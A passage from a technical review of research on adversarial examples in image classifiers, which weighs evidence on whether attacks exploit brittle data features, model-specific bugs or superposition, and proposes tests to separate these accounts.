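An experiment that removes a cause measures its effect on a whole network. Crawford and colleagues instead tried to determine whether each successful attack on an image classifier changed a predictive pattern in the data or exploited a bug specific to the model. Counting the attacks of each kind gives meaningful shares only if each attack depends on just one of these weaknesses, which was Lewontin's condition for sorting cases by cause.

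### Comparing a network with its copies

The method relies on transfer. Networks trained in the same way from different random seeds, and so with different initial weights, should learn the same predictive patterns, but each should have its own accidental flaws. Crawford and colleagues scored each attack in these steps:

1. Train the network to be attacked and four copies of it from different random seeds.
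2. Use PGD to change a test image until the attacked network gives a chosen wrong answer.
3. Average the four copies' class probabilities for the original image, and do the same for the attacked image.
4. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. This distance is zero when the probabilities are identical and largest when they have no class in common.
5. Divide it by the usual distance between unaltered images of the two classes involved.

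If $\bar f$ is the copies' average output, $x$ the original image with label $y$, and $x'$ the attacked image that the network assigns to class $t$, the score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\right)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

where $\rho_{y,t}$ is the usual distance from step 5. Dividing by it corrects for confidence, since networks that give more extreme probabilities produce larger distances. A score near 0 means that the copies hardly respond to the attack, so its success probably depends on a bug in the attacked network. A score near 1 means that their output changes as much as if someone had swapped a cat photograph for a dog photograph, which suggests that the attack changed a data feature they all use.

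Suppose there are only two classes and the copies assign 95% probability to the correct class of every unaltered photograph. With the standard definition of the distance, an attacked cat photograph would score as follows.

| Copies' average probability of "cat" after the attack | Score |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 93% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.93 |

Crawford and colleagues counted the attacks that scored below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. These cut-offs are strict, and an attack can score well above them without changing the copies' answer.

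### Checks with relabelled and augmented images

Crawford and colleagues repeated Nakkiran's relabelling experiment and found that a new network trained on examples built to avoid transfer learned almost nothing that generalized. This supports interpreting low scores as a sign of bugs.

They also used data augmentation, the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes applied to training images. Augmentation encourages a network to use patterns that survive these changes, so an attack that adds such a pattern should still work after them. With a budget of 16/255, ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after random augmentation. Examples built to avoid transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

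The difference is large, but the check compared extreme cases. The second group came from an attack designed to keep the copies' answers correct, and the budget was twice the usual one. The result does not show that a low-scoring example from an ordinary attack at 1/255 would behave the same way. An image that has barely crossed a decision boundary might also return to its correct label after a slight rotation, whatever pattern the attack used.

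### How the shares change with the budget

The main experiments used 100 steps of PGD and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | Low-scoring attacks as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | About 17% |
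| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | About 31% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | About 10% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | About 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 29.8% | About 6% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 26.1% | About 10% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 18.1% | About 16% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 2.3% | About 2% |

At 1/255, for example, the ordinary network misclassified 33.5% of the attacked images, and 51.4% of 33.5% is about 17%. The 17% is approximate because the network also misclassified 5.9% of images before any attack. Crawford and colleagues counted only attacks that changed the network's answer, so some of those 5.9% may not belong in the total. Leaving them all out lowers the estimate to about 14%. The correction is larger for the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 12.2% of unaltered images. Leaving those out would lower its figure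 at 8/255 from 10% to about 7%.

For the ordinary network, the share of successful attacks with low scores falls as the budget grows, but the number of images they fool rises at first. The bugs are still present at 8/255, since any change allowed at 1/255 is still allowed, and Nakkiran's attack exploited bugs with the larger budget. The shares therefore describe only the weaknesses that PGD uses. Crawford and colleagues concluded that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than altering a data feature, and that gradient-based attacks tend to alter data features once the budget is large enough.

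This also explains why adversarial training seems to make bugs more common at 8/255, where the low-scoring share is 26.1%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary network. The features an adversarially trained network uses are harder to change, so PGD relies on them less at this budget. But the training also protects against bugs. At 3/255, attacks of every kind lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4.6 percentage points, from 87.8% to 83.2%, whereas low-scoring attacks alone fooled the ordinary network on about 31% of images.

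### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that usually improves accuracy on new images. Adversarial training looks for a harmful change to each image, whereas SAM looks for a harmful change to the network's weights $w$:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\eta\|\le\rho} L(w+\eta, x, y)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ limits the size of the change $\eta$, which SAM approximates with a single gradient step. Training then favours flat regions, where a small change to the weights hardly raises the loss.

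In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found that SAM also makes networks slightly more robust. SAM raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 37.9% to 51.2% under PGD at 1/255, and from 94.5% to 95.4% on unaltered images. They argued that SAM teaches networks to use robust features. To support this, they proved that SAM increases the relative weight of the robust value in a linear classifier that combines one robust input value with many weak ones. But the predicted increase is tiny for small weight changes, about 0.7% if each weight can change by up to 0.1. Adversarial training doubles the relative weight when the attack can cancel half of the average difference that makes the weak values useful.

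Crawford and colleagues proposed that SAM protects against bugs instead. They trained the attacked network and its copies with SAM and repeated the scoring.

| Budget | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, SAM | Attacks scoring below 0.05, ordinary training | Attacks scoring below 0.05, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 32.3% | 8.0% |
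| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 10.4% | 1.8% |

At 1/255, low-scoring attacks fell from about 17% of all test images to about 2%. Leaving out images misclassified before the attack would lower the 2% to about 1.5%, assuming accuracy on unaltered images was the same as Zhang and colleagues measured.

They then estimated how large a change is needed to alter the data features a network uses. They followed the gradients of the attacked network's copies to find the smallest change that fooled the attacked network itself, so that the search would favour weaknesses the networks share. The average L2 size of this change was 0.38 with both ordinary training and SAM, and 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM therefore did not seem to make the shared features more robust.

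The results also show why the share of attacks that use a weakness can differ greatly from how much that weakness contributes to vulnerability. At 3/255, SAM reduced low-scoring attacks from about 31% of all test images to about 7%, yet robust accuracy rose by only 3.8 percentage points. PGD still fooled nearly all of these images, but with higher-scoring attacks. If SAM removed bugs, an attacker could usually exploit another weakness at this budget.

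Some of the higher scores could reflect better transfer between the copies rather than the removal of bugs. SAM makes networks slightly robust, and *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that attacks on slightly robust networks transfer better than attacks on ordinary or very robust ones. But better transfer alone would not explain the increase in robust accuracy at 1/255.

### Sharpness near the decision boundary

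Crawford and colleagues suggested that sharpness in the loss underlies the bugs. They plotted the loss for the wrong class as they moved adversarial examples in two random directions. The loss rose steeply around a low-scoring example, but changed about as gently around a high-scoring one as around a natural image.

The steepness may instead reflect how far an example has moved past the decision boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, followed PGD attacks step by step. Their measure of sharpness peaked at the boundary, then fell nearly to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. The measure includes the factor $\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class $j$. With two classes, this factor is 0.50 when both are equally likely and 0.02 when the network is 99% confident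 in one. A low-scoring example might therefore look sharp only because the attacked network still has low confidence in its prediction.

The comparison is indirect, because Walter and colleagues measured sensitivity to changes in the weights, while Crawford and colleagues plotted changes to the image. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) points out that measured sensitivity to the weights can change when the weights are rewritten in a way that leaves the network's predictions the same. This is a problem when comparing networks, but not when following one attack on a fixed network. Comparing low-scoring and high-scoring examples on which the attacked network is equally confident would help separate the two explanations.

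### Why robust datasets give little protection

The scores also help explain why the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues protects networks only against weak attacks. When Crawford and colleagues trained an ordinary network on their own version of this dataset, its robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255. The adversarially trained network reached 83.2% at 3/255 and 61.6% at 8/255.

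One possible reason is that robust features do not protect against bugs. But only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.05, so the copies usually responded to the attack too. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the new network had learned non-robust features again. To check, they used it to build another "robust" dataset by the same method. As in the non-robust dataset, the images looked mostly like their starting images rather than the classes they were supposed to represent.

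*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that a dataset does not determine how a network recognises its images, because robust and non-robust features are entangled. A robust feature may be built from several brittle patterns that are useful by themselves. An image made to contain the robust feature then also contains the brittle patterns, and nothing in ordinary training discourages the network from using them.

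The low share at 8/255 is weak evidence that this network has few bugs, because PGD also rarely exploited them in the ordinary network at that budget. At 3/255, 27.8% of successful attacks scored below 0.05, close to the ordinary network's 32.3%. Higher-scoring attacks at this budget fooled the network on about 42% of all test images, so bugs alone cannot explain its lack of robustness if the metric is right.

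### When copies share a weakness

A high score shows that the copies respond to the attack, but not why. They have the same architecture, training images and procedure, so they may share weaknesses that don't come from brittle patterns in the data. In toy networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that similar arrangements of overlapping features raised transfer from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers share such arrangements too. When they trained CIFAR-10 transformers from different random seeds, the overlaps between class directions correlated at 0.99 across networks with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and at 0.80 across those with a 10-dimensional one. An attack that exploited these overlaps could score high without changing any non-robust feature.

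The training process could have the same effect, as in Vardi and colleagues' idealised setting, where one change fools every network that training could produce. An experimenter could test for weaknesses that come from a particular training recipe by adding copies with other architectures and learning objectives. This would probably lower some high scores, since Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks with different objectives.

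But networks that differ too much may not use the same data features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task where attacks do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. A low score from such a mixed group would not show that the attack exploited a bug.

### When a low score hides a data feature

An attack that changes a shared pattern can get a low score even when the networks are identically trained copies. Suppose each network subtracts a "dog" score from a "cat" score and converts the difference into a probability. An attack weakens a texture that all the networks use, lowering the difference by 2.5 in each. The attacked network was less confident than the copies, and its difference falls from 2 to −0.5, so it classifies the photograph as "dog". The copies' differences fall from 8 to 5.5, which lowers their probability of "cat" only from 99.97%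 to 99.59%. The attack scores about 0.04 and counts as a bug, although it lowered the difference equally in every network.

This is most likely with small budgets, because most successful attacks are then on images already close to the attacked network's boundary. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested attacks that look for the smallest successful change and found that they hardly transferred, even to an earlier version of the same network saved after 80 of its 100 training epochs. The two versions had probably learned much the same patterns, so an attack that only just succeeds can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to bugs.

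Similar networks can also rely on the same patterns to different degrees. Waseda and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and initial weights, then altered each image to make the two networks give different, randomly chosen wrong answers. New networks trained on the altered images reached 50.1% accuracy on unaltered images when the labels were the first network's wrong answers, and 59.2% when they were the second's. Leakage of robust features may explain some of this accuracy, since the targets were random. But the results suggest that one altered image can contain useful patterns for two wrong classes, and that each network responds more strongly to a different one.

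### Cut-offs and mixed attacks

No natural boundary separates low scores from high ones, so the share of attacks classed as bugs depends on the chosen cut-off. At 1/255, the share of successful attacks on the ordinary network classed as bugs is 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01, 51.4% with 0.05 and 64.3% with 0.10. The cut-off also affects the explanation of SAM. With a cut-off of 0.05, the share of all test images with low-scoring attacks fell by about 15 percentage points, more than the 12.6-point fall in the share misclassified under attack. With 0.01, it fell by less than 8 points, so higher-scoring attacks must have become less common too.

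The shares also depend on the dataset. On SVHN, 22.3% of successful attacks on the ordinary network at 3/255 scored below 0.05, but only 0.4% scored below 0.01, compared with 14.3% on CIFAR-10. SAM reduced the share below 0.05 to zero and raised robust accuracy from 47.7% to 64.0%. The shares depend on the attack too. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested transfer between two copies of an ImageNet network and suggested that the methods best at fooling the attacked network may transfer least.

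Crawford and colleagues treat bugs and the use of data features as the ends of a continuum, and note that even attacks designed to exploit bugs may change some data features. An intermediate score could come from a mixture of bugs and data features or from a data feature that only some copies use, and sorting attacks into two groups hides this difference.

### Other ways to examine a single attack

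Waseda and colleagues also recorded which wrong answer a second network gives. Crawford and colleagues' score leaves this out, so an attack can score high even if one network labels a cat "dog" and the copies label it "frog". In one test, 4,586 attacks with an L2 budget of 1.0 fooled a ResNet-18. A second network with a different architecture classified 85% of these correctly, made the same mistake on 9% and made a different one on 5%.

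Researchers can also look inside the attacked network. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, added noise to each unit of a hidden layer and used the amount of noise to classify the unit as robust or non-robust. The resulting features were closely related to the network's wrong answers. However, this method does not show whether a non-robust unit responds to a real pattern in the images or to an accident of training.

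Another method, from Shamir and colleagues, splits each attack's change to the input into a part along the data manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They suggested that the perpendicular directions correspond roughly to non-robust features, but model-specific bugs could lie in those directions too. When they restricted PGD to directions along the manifold, the attack needed much larger changes to succeed. However, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximated the manifold in two other ways and found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones.

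| Method | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Compare the copies' outputs before and after the attack | Do similarly trained networks respond to the change? |
| Compare two networks' wrong answers | Do they make the same mistake? |
| Add noise to hidden units | Which units in this network are fragile? |
| Split the change along and across the manifold | Which part of the change can fool the network by itself? |

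The categories overlap. An attack that reverses a faint texture could score high, make two networks give the same wrong answer, act through fragile units and be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. Applying several methods to the same attacks would show how often these properties occur together.

Splitting the change comes closest to testing what caused a particular error, because an experimenter can remove one part and see whether the attack still works. Crawford and colleagues' method could include a similar test if researchers could isolate and remove the part of a change that affects the copies. If the attacked network still gave the wrong answer, the shared pattern would not have been necessary for that error, even if the original attack had scored high.

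## What indirect evidence can and cannot show

Nobody knows how to remove superposition, or several other suspected causes, from a practical network without changing much else, so researchers also use indirect evidence. They show that a hypothesis fits known facts, measure a proxy, observe what else changes when a network becomes robust, or compare many networks. The case for superposition relies on all four.

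### Facts that several accounts explain

Gorton and Lewis list six well-known facts about adversarial examples and argue that superposition could explain them all. For most of these facts, at least one rival account makes the same prediction.

| Fact | Explanation from superposition | Explanation from a rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all networks have adversarial examples | An attacker can activate all the features that overlap with a target, layer by layer | Small effects add up in any nearly linear function |
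| The changes look like noise | The activated features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target | Attacks leave the data manifold, or change patterns that people do not use |
| Attacks transfer | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | Networks learn the same brittle patterns |
| Adversarial training is difficult and lowers accuracy | Less superposition means less capacity | Networks must give up useful patterns and need more data |
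| Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret | Each neuron can stand for one concept | Networks give up the patterns that people cannot recognise |
| Networks can learn a task from mislabelled, attacked images | Attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features | Attacks add brittle patterns of the wrong class |

A fact supports one account over another only if it is more likely under that account. Suppose each of the six facts has a probability of 0.9 if superposition is the cause and 0.8 if brittle patterns are. Even if the facts were independent, together they would favour superposition by only $(0.9/0.8)^6$, or about 2 to 1. A single fact with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would favour it by 9 to 1.

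Superposition also explains some of these facts less well than others, and it cannot explain why linear classifiers with no hidden layer are vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues designed the relabelling experiment to test for brittle patterns, and the result matched their prediction. By contrast, researchers already knew all six facts when Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in 2022, so none of these facts tested a prediction that superposition researchers had made in advance.

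The finding that attacks are nearly perpendicular to the data manifold also fits both the decision-boundary accounts and the interference account. Stevinson and colleagues point out that natural images rarely activate features in the combinations that an interference attack needs, so such attacks should usually leave the manifold. Their prediction that attacks transfer better between networks with similar overlaps is more informative because it is more specific.

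### Reconstruction error as a proxy

For a practical network, Gorton and Lewis had to use a proxy for superposition. They took versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three adversarially, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the network's four stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. (The stage widths listed in the paper, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50, so there may be an error in the description.)

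They expected superposition to increase the reconstruction error because the autoencoder has more features to learn, more of them are active on each image, and overlapping features are harder to tell apart. They concluded that robust networks have less superposition. The only alternative explanation they saw was that some other change lowers the error, and they had no hypothesis for what that change could be.

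One possibility is a change in how strongly features are activated. Suppose a layer has 100 features at right angles, so there is no superposition. Each image activates 20 of them, and an autoencoder has learned all 100 but can use only 10 at a time. If the 20 active features are equally strong, the best reconstruction misses half of the squared length of the activations. If 10 of them are only a tenth as strong as the other 10, it misses about 1%. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, but this would not remove the difference if each image strongly activates a different set of features.

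Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found evidence of another such change in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Elimadi trained two copies further on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other adversarially. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained copy's activations with 2.65% less error, in line with the ResNet-18 result. But the variance of those activations was also more concentrated in a few directions, and stronger adversarial training generally increased this concentration.

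Concentrating variance in fewer directions can by itself lower the reconstruction error. Suppose the $i$-th largest variance in a layer with 768 dimensions is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. A reconstruction that keeps only the 32 directions with the most variance misses 44% of the total variance when $\alpha$ is 1, but only 27% when $\alpha$ is 1.2. This calculation doesn't depend on how many features the layer represents or whether they overlap. The greater concentration in GPT-2 could result from a loss of features, so Elimadi's finding doesn't show that superposition stayed the same. But the finding provides an alternative explanation of the kind Gorton and Lewis could not think of.

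The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that untested confounders limit what the ResNet-18 result shows about the number of features or their interference. It cites a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

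Gorton and Lewis argued that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone later finds another explanation. How much credit depends on whether rival accounts would have predicted it too. For example, if adversarial training makes networks give up brittle patterns, the networks should have fewer features to represent, and their activations should be easier to reconstruct.

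### More active features under attack

Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features active on 100,000 images before and after attacks on ResNet-18. If attacks exploit interference, they should activate many features at once.

| Part of the network | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
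| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, while the one-step attack increased it by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggested that PGD is better at exploiting interference that builds up through the layers. But if the one-step attack also made the network misclassify many images, an attack can succeed without activating extra features in the last stage. Comparing only successful attacks of each kind would help to show whether this happens.

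The increase under PGD could have other causes. An autoencoder trained on natural images may use more features to reconstruct any unusual activation. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies the image, which may produce larger activations and push more features above their thresholds. Useful controls would include random noise that changes the last stage's activations as much as PGD does, and PGD attacks stopped as soon as the predicted label changes.

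### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different proxy and found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but measure how evenly its features are used. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the effective number of features is

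$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four equally used features give $F = 4$. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues divide $F$ by the number of neurons and define superposition as a ratio above 1. This differs from the definition based on overlapping directions. Any four features in a three-neuron layer must overlap, but the uneven case has a ratio of only 0.85, so it doesn't count as superposition under the ratio definition.

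They tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. Its values correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. On another task, when the autoencoder's sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder, so they recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings.

A comparison may be unfair even with identical settings. If adversarial training doubled the size of all activations, the squared reconstruction error would quadruple but the sparsity penalty would only double. Unless the experimenter had first rescaled the activations, the same setting would then discourage active features half as strongly, which could raise their count.

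Bereska and colleagues trained networks adversarially on several image datasets and found that the effective number of features could rise or fall. It rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the last layers rose as much as fourfold.

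They proposed that the effect depends on how demanding the task is relative to the network's capacity. In the "abundance" regime, a network has spare capacity and gains features, while in the "scarcity" regime it loses them. Some results did not fit this pattern. For example, mild adversarial training sometimes increased the feature count, while stronger training reduced it below its original value.

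These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-18 trained on it probably has little spare capacity, and a loss of features would also be expected in the scarcity regime. The two proxies can also rank the same pair of layers in opposite orders. Suppose one layer has ten equally used features at right angles, with two active on each image, and another has five such features, with four active on each image. The first layer has the higher effective number. But an autoencoder limited to two active features reconstructs the first layer perfectly and misses half of the squared length in the second. Applying both proxies to the same networks would show how often their rankings differ in practice.

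Bereska and colleagues wrote that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If their proxy is valid, the results do contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. But a network could gain features and still become more robust if its features were arranged so that their overlaps were harder to exploit, or if other effects of training outweighed the added interference. Bereska and colleagues left the exact causal connection to future work.

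### Side effects of adversarial training

Gorton and Lewis compared training methods, but they described adversarial training as an intervention on robustness and concluded that robustness controls superposition in ResNet-18. Besides increasing robustness, adversarial training makes input gradients smaller, moves decision boundaries, discourages the use of brittle patterns and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Any of these changes could affect how many features a layer represents.

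At least two causal chains could explain why adversarially trained networks are more robust and have less superposition. Adversarial training might reduce superposition, which then makes the network robust. Or it might make the network ignore brittle patterns, which both makes it robust and leaves it with fewer features to store. Reducing superposition by some other method would improve robustness in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

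Elimadi found that adversarial training made some toy networks drop exactly the weak features, which seems to support the chain through brittle patterns. However, adversarial training also made networks drop more features when all the features were equally strong, so weakness cannot be the only reason features are dropped. Elimadi also restricted the experiments to sparsity levels where adversarial training consistently had this effect. At lower levels, ordinary and adversarially trained networks both dropped most features, and at very high levels both kept them all.

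Reduced ability is another possible side effect. In one test of the GPT-2 pair, each copy had to complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. The robust copy activated 36% fewer autoencoder features, but it was also worse at the task. Its total probability for correct years exceeded its total for incorrect years by 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary copy. Elimadi therefore noted that the lower feature count could reflect weaker ability. In another test, each copy had to identify which of two people was the recipient of an action. Both were right more than 99% of the time, but the robust copy still activated 26% fewer features.

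Even when ability is matched, the result depends on the measure of simplicity. Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each copy's behaviour in the recipient test. Reproducing 70% of the behaviour took 1,000 connections in the robust copy and 512 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 95% took 2,000 in the robust copy and 16,000 in the ordinary one.

Showing that adversarial training reduces superposition would not show that reducing superposition makes a network robust. Adversarial training could reduce superposition and increase robustness through separate mechanisms. Toy networks are the only ones in which researchers have directly tested whether reducing superposition increases robustness.

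### Confounding in comparisons between networks

Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks with more features per dimension were easier to attack. According to an informal online review of the evidence about adversarial examples, this is only a correlation. Networks that learn more features might be more vulnerable simply because an attacker has more features to exploit.

This objection has a good answer for toy networks. If a network stores every feature at right angles to the others, a change to one input value affects only the matching output. When the correct output changes in the same way, the attack causes no additional error, however many features there are. The number of classes alone also could not explain the differences in robustness in the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues. The objection remains unanswered for practical networks because nobody has varied the number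 of features and their overlap separately. The reviewer usefully suggested testing whether vulnerability changes when the numbers of features and neurons increase by the same factor.

The correlation across Salvatore and colleagues' 18 networks has a similar weakness, with adversarial training as the possible confounder.

The reviewer also questioned the measure itself. For a compression matrix $W$ and $m$ dimensions, the number of features per dimension is estimated as $\|W\|_F^2/m$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Doubling every weight in a layer quadruples this estimate, even though it doesn't change any predicted class in a ReLU classifier without bias terms.

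This problem does not arise in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, which use the same matrix to compress and rebuild the input. Doubling the weights would make the reconstruction four times too large, so training keeps the vector for each represented feature close to length 1. The reviewer accepted this reply. The measure still cannot be applied directly to practical networks. Bereska and colleagues found that it gave the wrong scale even for toy networks when they calculated it from a sparse autoencoder's weights.

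A measure that does not depend on scale is the capacity that a layer devotes to each feature. Shi and colleagues define it as

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and two equally strong features that share a direction have a capacity of 1/2 each. This measure requires knowing the features, however, which is the main difficulty in practical networks.

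### The argument from deep, narrow networks

The reviewer's main objection was that if narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size and performance. But *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that deep, narrow networks are more robust for the same amount of computation.

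In an online reply, Xander Davies questioned whether this prediction follows from the superposition hypothesis. He would expect two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons to have similar amounts of superposition. The reviewer responded that if a layer must carry a certain amount of information about each input, a narrow layer must carry more per neuron.

Whether a deeper network with the same number of neurons has more features per neuron depends on how the features are distributed over the layers. Suppose two networks each represent 1,200 features and have 1,200 neurons, one in 12 layers of 100 and the other in 3 layers of 400. If every layer must represent all the features, the deep network has 12 features per neuron and the shallow one has 3. If each feature appears in only one layer and the features are spread evenly, both have 1. Telling these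 cases apart requires evidence about what each layer represents, which a comparison of robust accuracy does not provide.

Robustness also depends on network shape in a less simple way than the argument assumes. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* found that neither depth nor width correlated substantially with robustness, and that networks using the same amount of computation differed widely in robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness, but narrowing the last stage could improve it. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) reported that greater width can improve both ordinary and robust accuracy while weakening the regularising effect of adversarial training. Because adversarial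 training may change superposition, these results do not show how width affects superposition in networks trained without it.

### Adding up verdicts on the evidence

The reviewer assessed how well two hypotheses explained each of seven lines of evidence and gave a verdict. One hypothesis was that attacks exploit useful features of the data, and the other was that they exploit bugs.

| Evidence | Verdict |
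|---|---|
| Robust networks tend to be easier to interpret, and the reverse | Inconclusive |
| Attacks transfer | Inconclusive |
| Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy | Inconclusive |
| Networks learn from relabelled, attacked images | Strong support for features |
| Attacks designed not to transfer teach new networks almost nothing | Mixed, with some support for features |
| Superposition is linked to vulnerability | Moderate support for features |
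| Kernels contain useful features that people cannot interpret | Weak support for features |

The reviewer concluded that adversarial examples are mostly features. Considering what both hypotheses predict gives this method an advantage over Gorton and Lewis's table, which gives only the explanation from superposition. Three of the facts in that table are inconclusive here.

Combining the lines of evidence is harder to justify because they are not independent. If three independent findings each favoured features by 4 to 1, their combined support for features would be 64 to 1. But if one finding made the other two almost certain under either hypothesis, the combined support would stay close to 4 to 1. Transfer, the relabelling experiments and the kernel results may all reflect the same brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks transferred best to the architectures that learned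 most from relabelled images, so counting both results in full would count some evidence twice. To avoid this, a reviewer would have to estimate how strongly each new finding favours one hypothesis, given the findings already counted.

The verdict on superposition depends heavily on judgement. Davies was surprised by it because he thought the toy networks gave a plausible reason for adversarial examples to be both common and bugs. A confounder would weaken this evidence for bugs, but would not turn it into evidence for features. Only the argument from deep, narrow networks could do that, and Davies also asked how the features hypothesis explains the result about network shape. If both sides had stated how likely they thought each finding was under each hypothesis, it would be easier to see where they disagreed.

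Whether bugs are common by default seems to depend on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues' scores for individual attacks suggest that ordinary PGD often exploits bugs when the budget is small. This later result weakens the reviewer's argument that bugs are uncommon by default because Nakkiran had to add a special term to the attack's loss to produce them.

Both hypotheses can be true, because one attack can use both brittle patterns and interference. The contributions of joint causes also need not add up to 100%, so even overwhelming evidence for the features hypothesis would not show that superposition contributes little.

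### Tests that could separate the accounts

Tests are more informative when the accounts predict different results. The table compares the results we would expect if the main cause were superposition, brittle patterns, or sensitivity in directions perpendicular to the data.

| Test | Superposition | Brittle patterns | Sensitivity off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce overlaps while the network keeps using the same patterns | Attacks need larger changes | Little effect | Little effect |
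| Make a brittle pattern useless for predicting the label, without changing overlaps | Little effect | Attacks need larger changes | Little effect |
| Start training with smaller weights in directions where the data do not vary | Little effect | Little effect | Attacks need larger changes |
| Compare transfer between networks with similar and different overlaps | More transfer when overlaps are similar | No difference if the networks use the same patterns | No difference caused by overlaps |
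| Examine the features that an attack activates | They overlap with the target class | They help to predict the target class on unaltered images | Neither is required |

Reducing overlaps is the most direct test of superposition but also the hardest. An experimenter can remove them completely only by widening the layer or removing features, and either change could affect robustness in other ways. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, might offer a partial test without adversarial training, since Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the effective number of features in small networks by up to half. But dropout also lowered accuracy and may spread each feature over more neurons.

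Researchers could examine which features PGD activates, using the ResNet-18 networks and autoencoders that Gorton and Lewis used. Similar classes often overlap, so many features will both overlap with the target class and help to predict it, and only features with just one of these properties will be informative. If PGD mainly activates features that overlap with the target but do not predict it, that would support interference as the cause. If it mainly activates predictive features with little overlap, that would support brittle patterns.

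The transfer test could use the image classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from one pretrained network, because the order of the class directions varied randomly between classifiers. An experimenter could attack one classifier and test whether the attacks transfer better to those with a similar order. If order made no difference, similar overlaps between classes would not explain transfer among these classifiers. Overlaps in earlier layers still might, because all the classifiers could have inherited them from the pretrained network. Repeating the test with separately pretrained networks would help rule this out.
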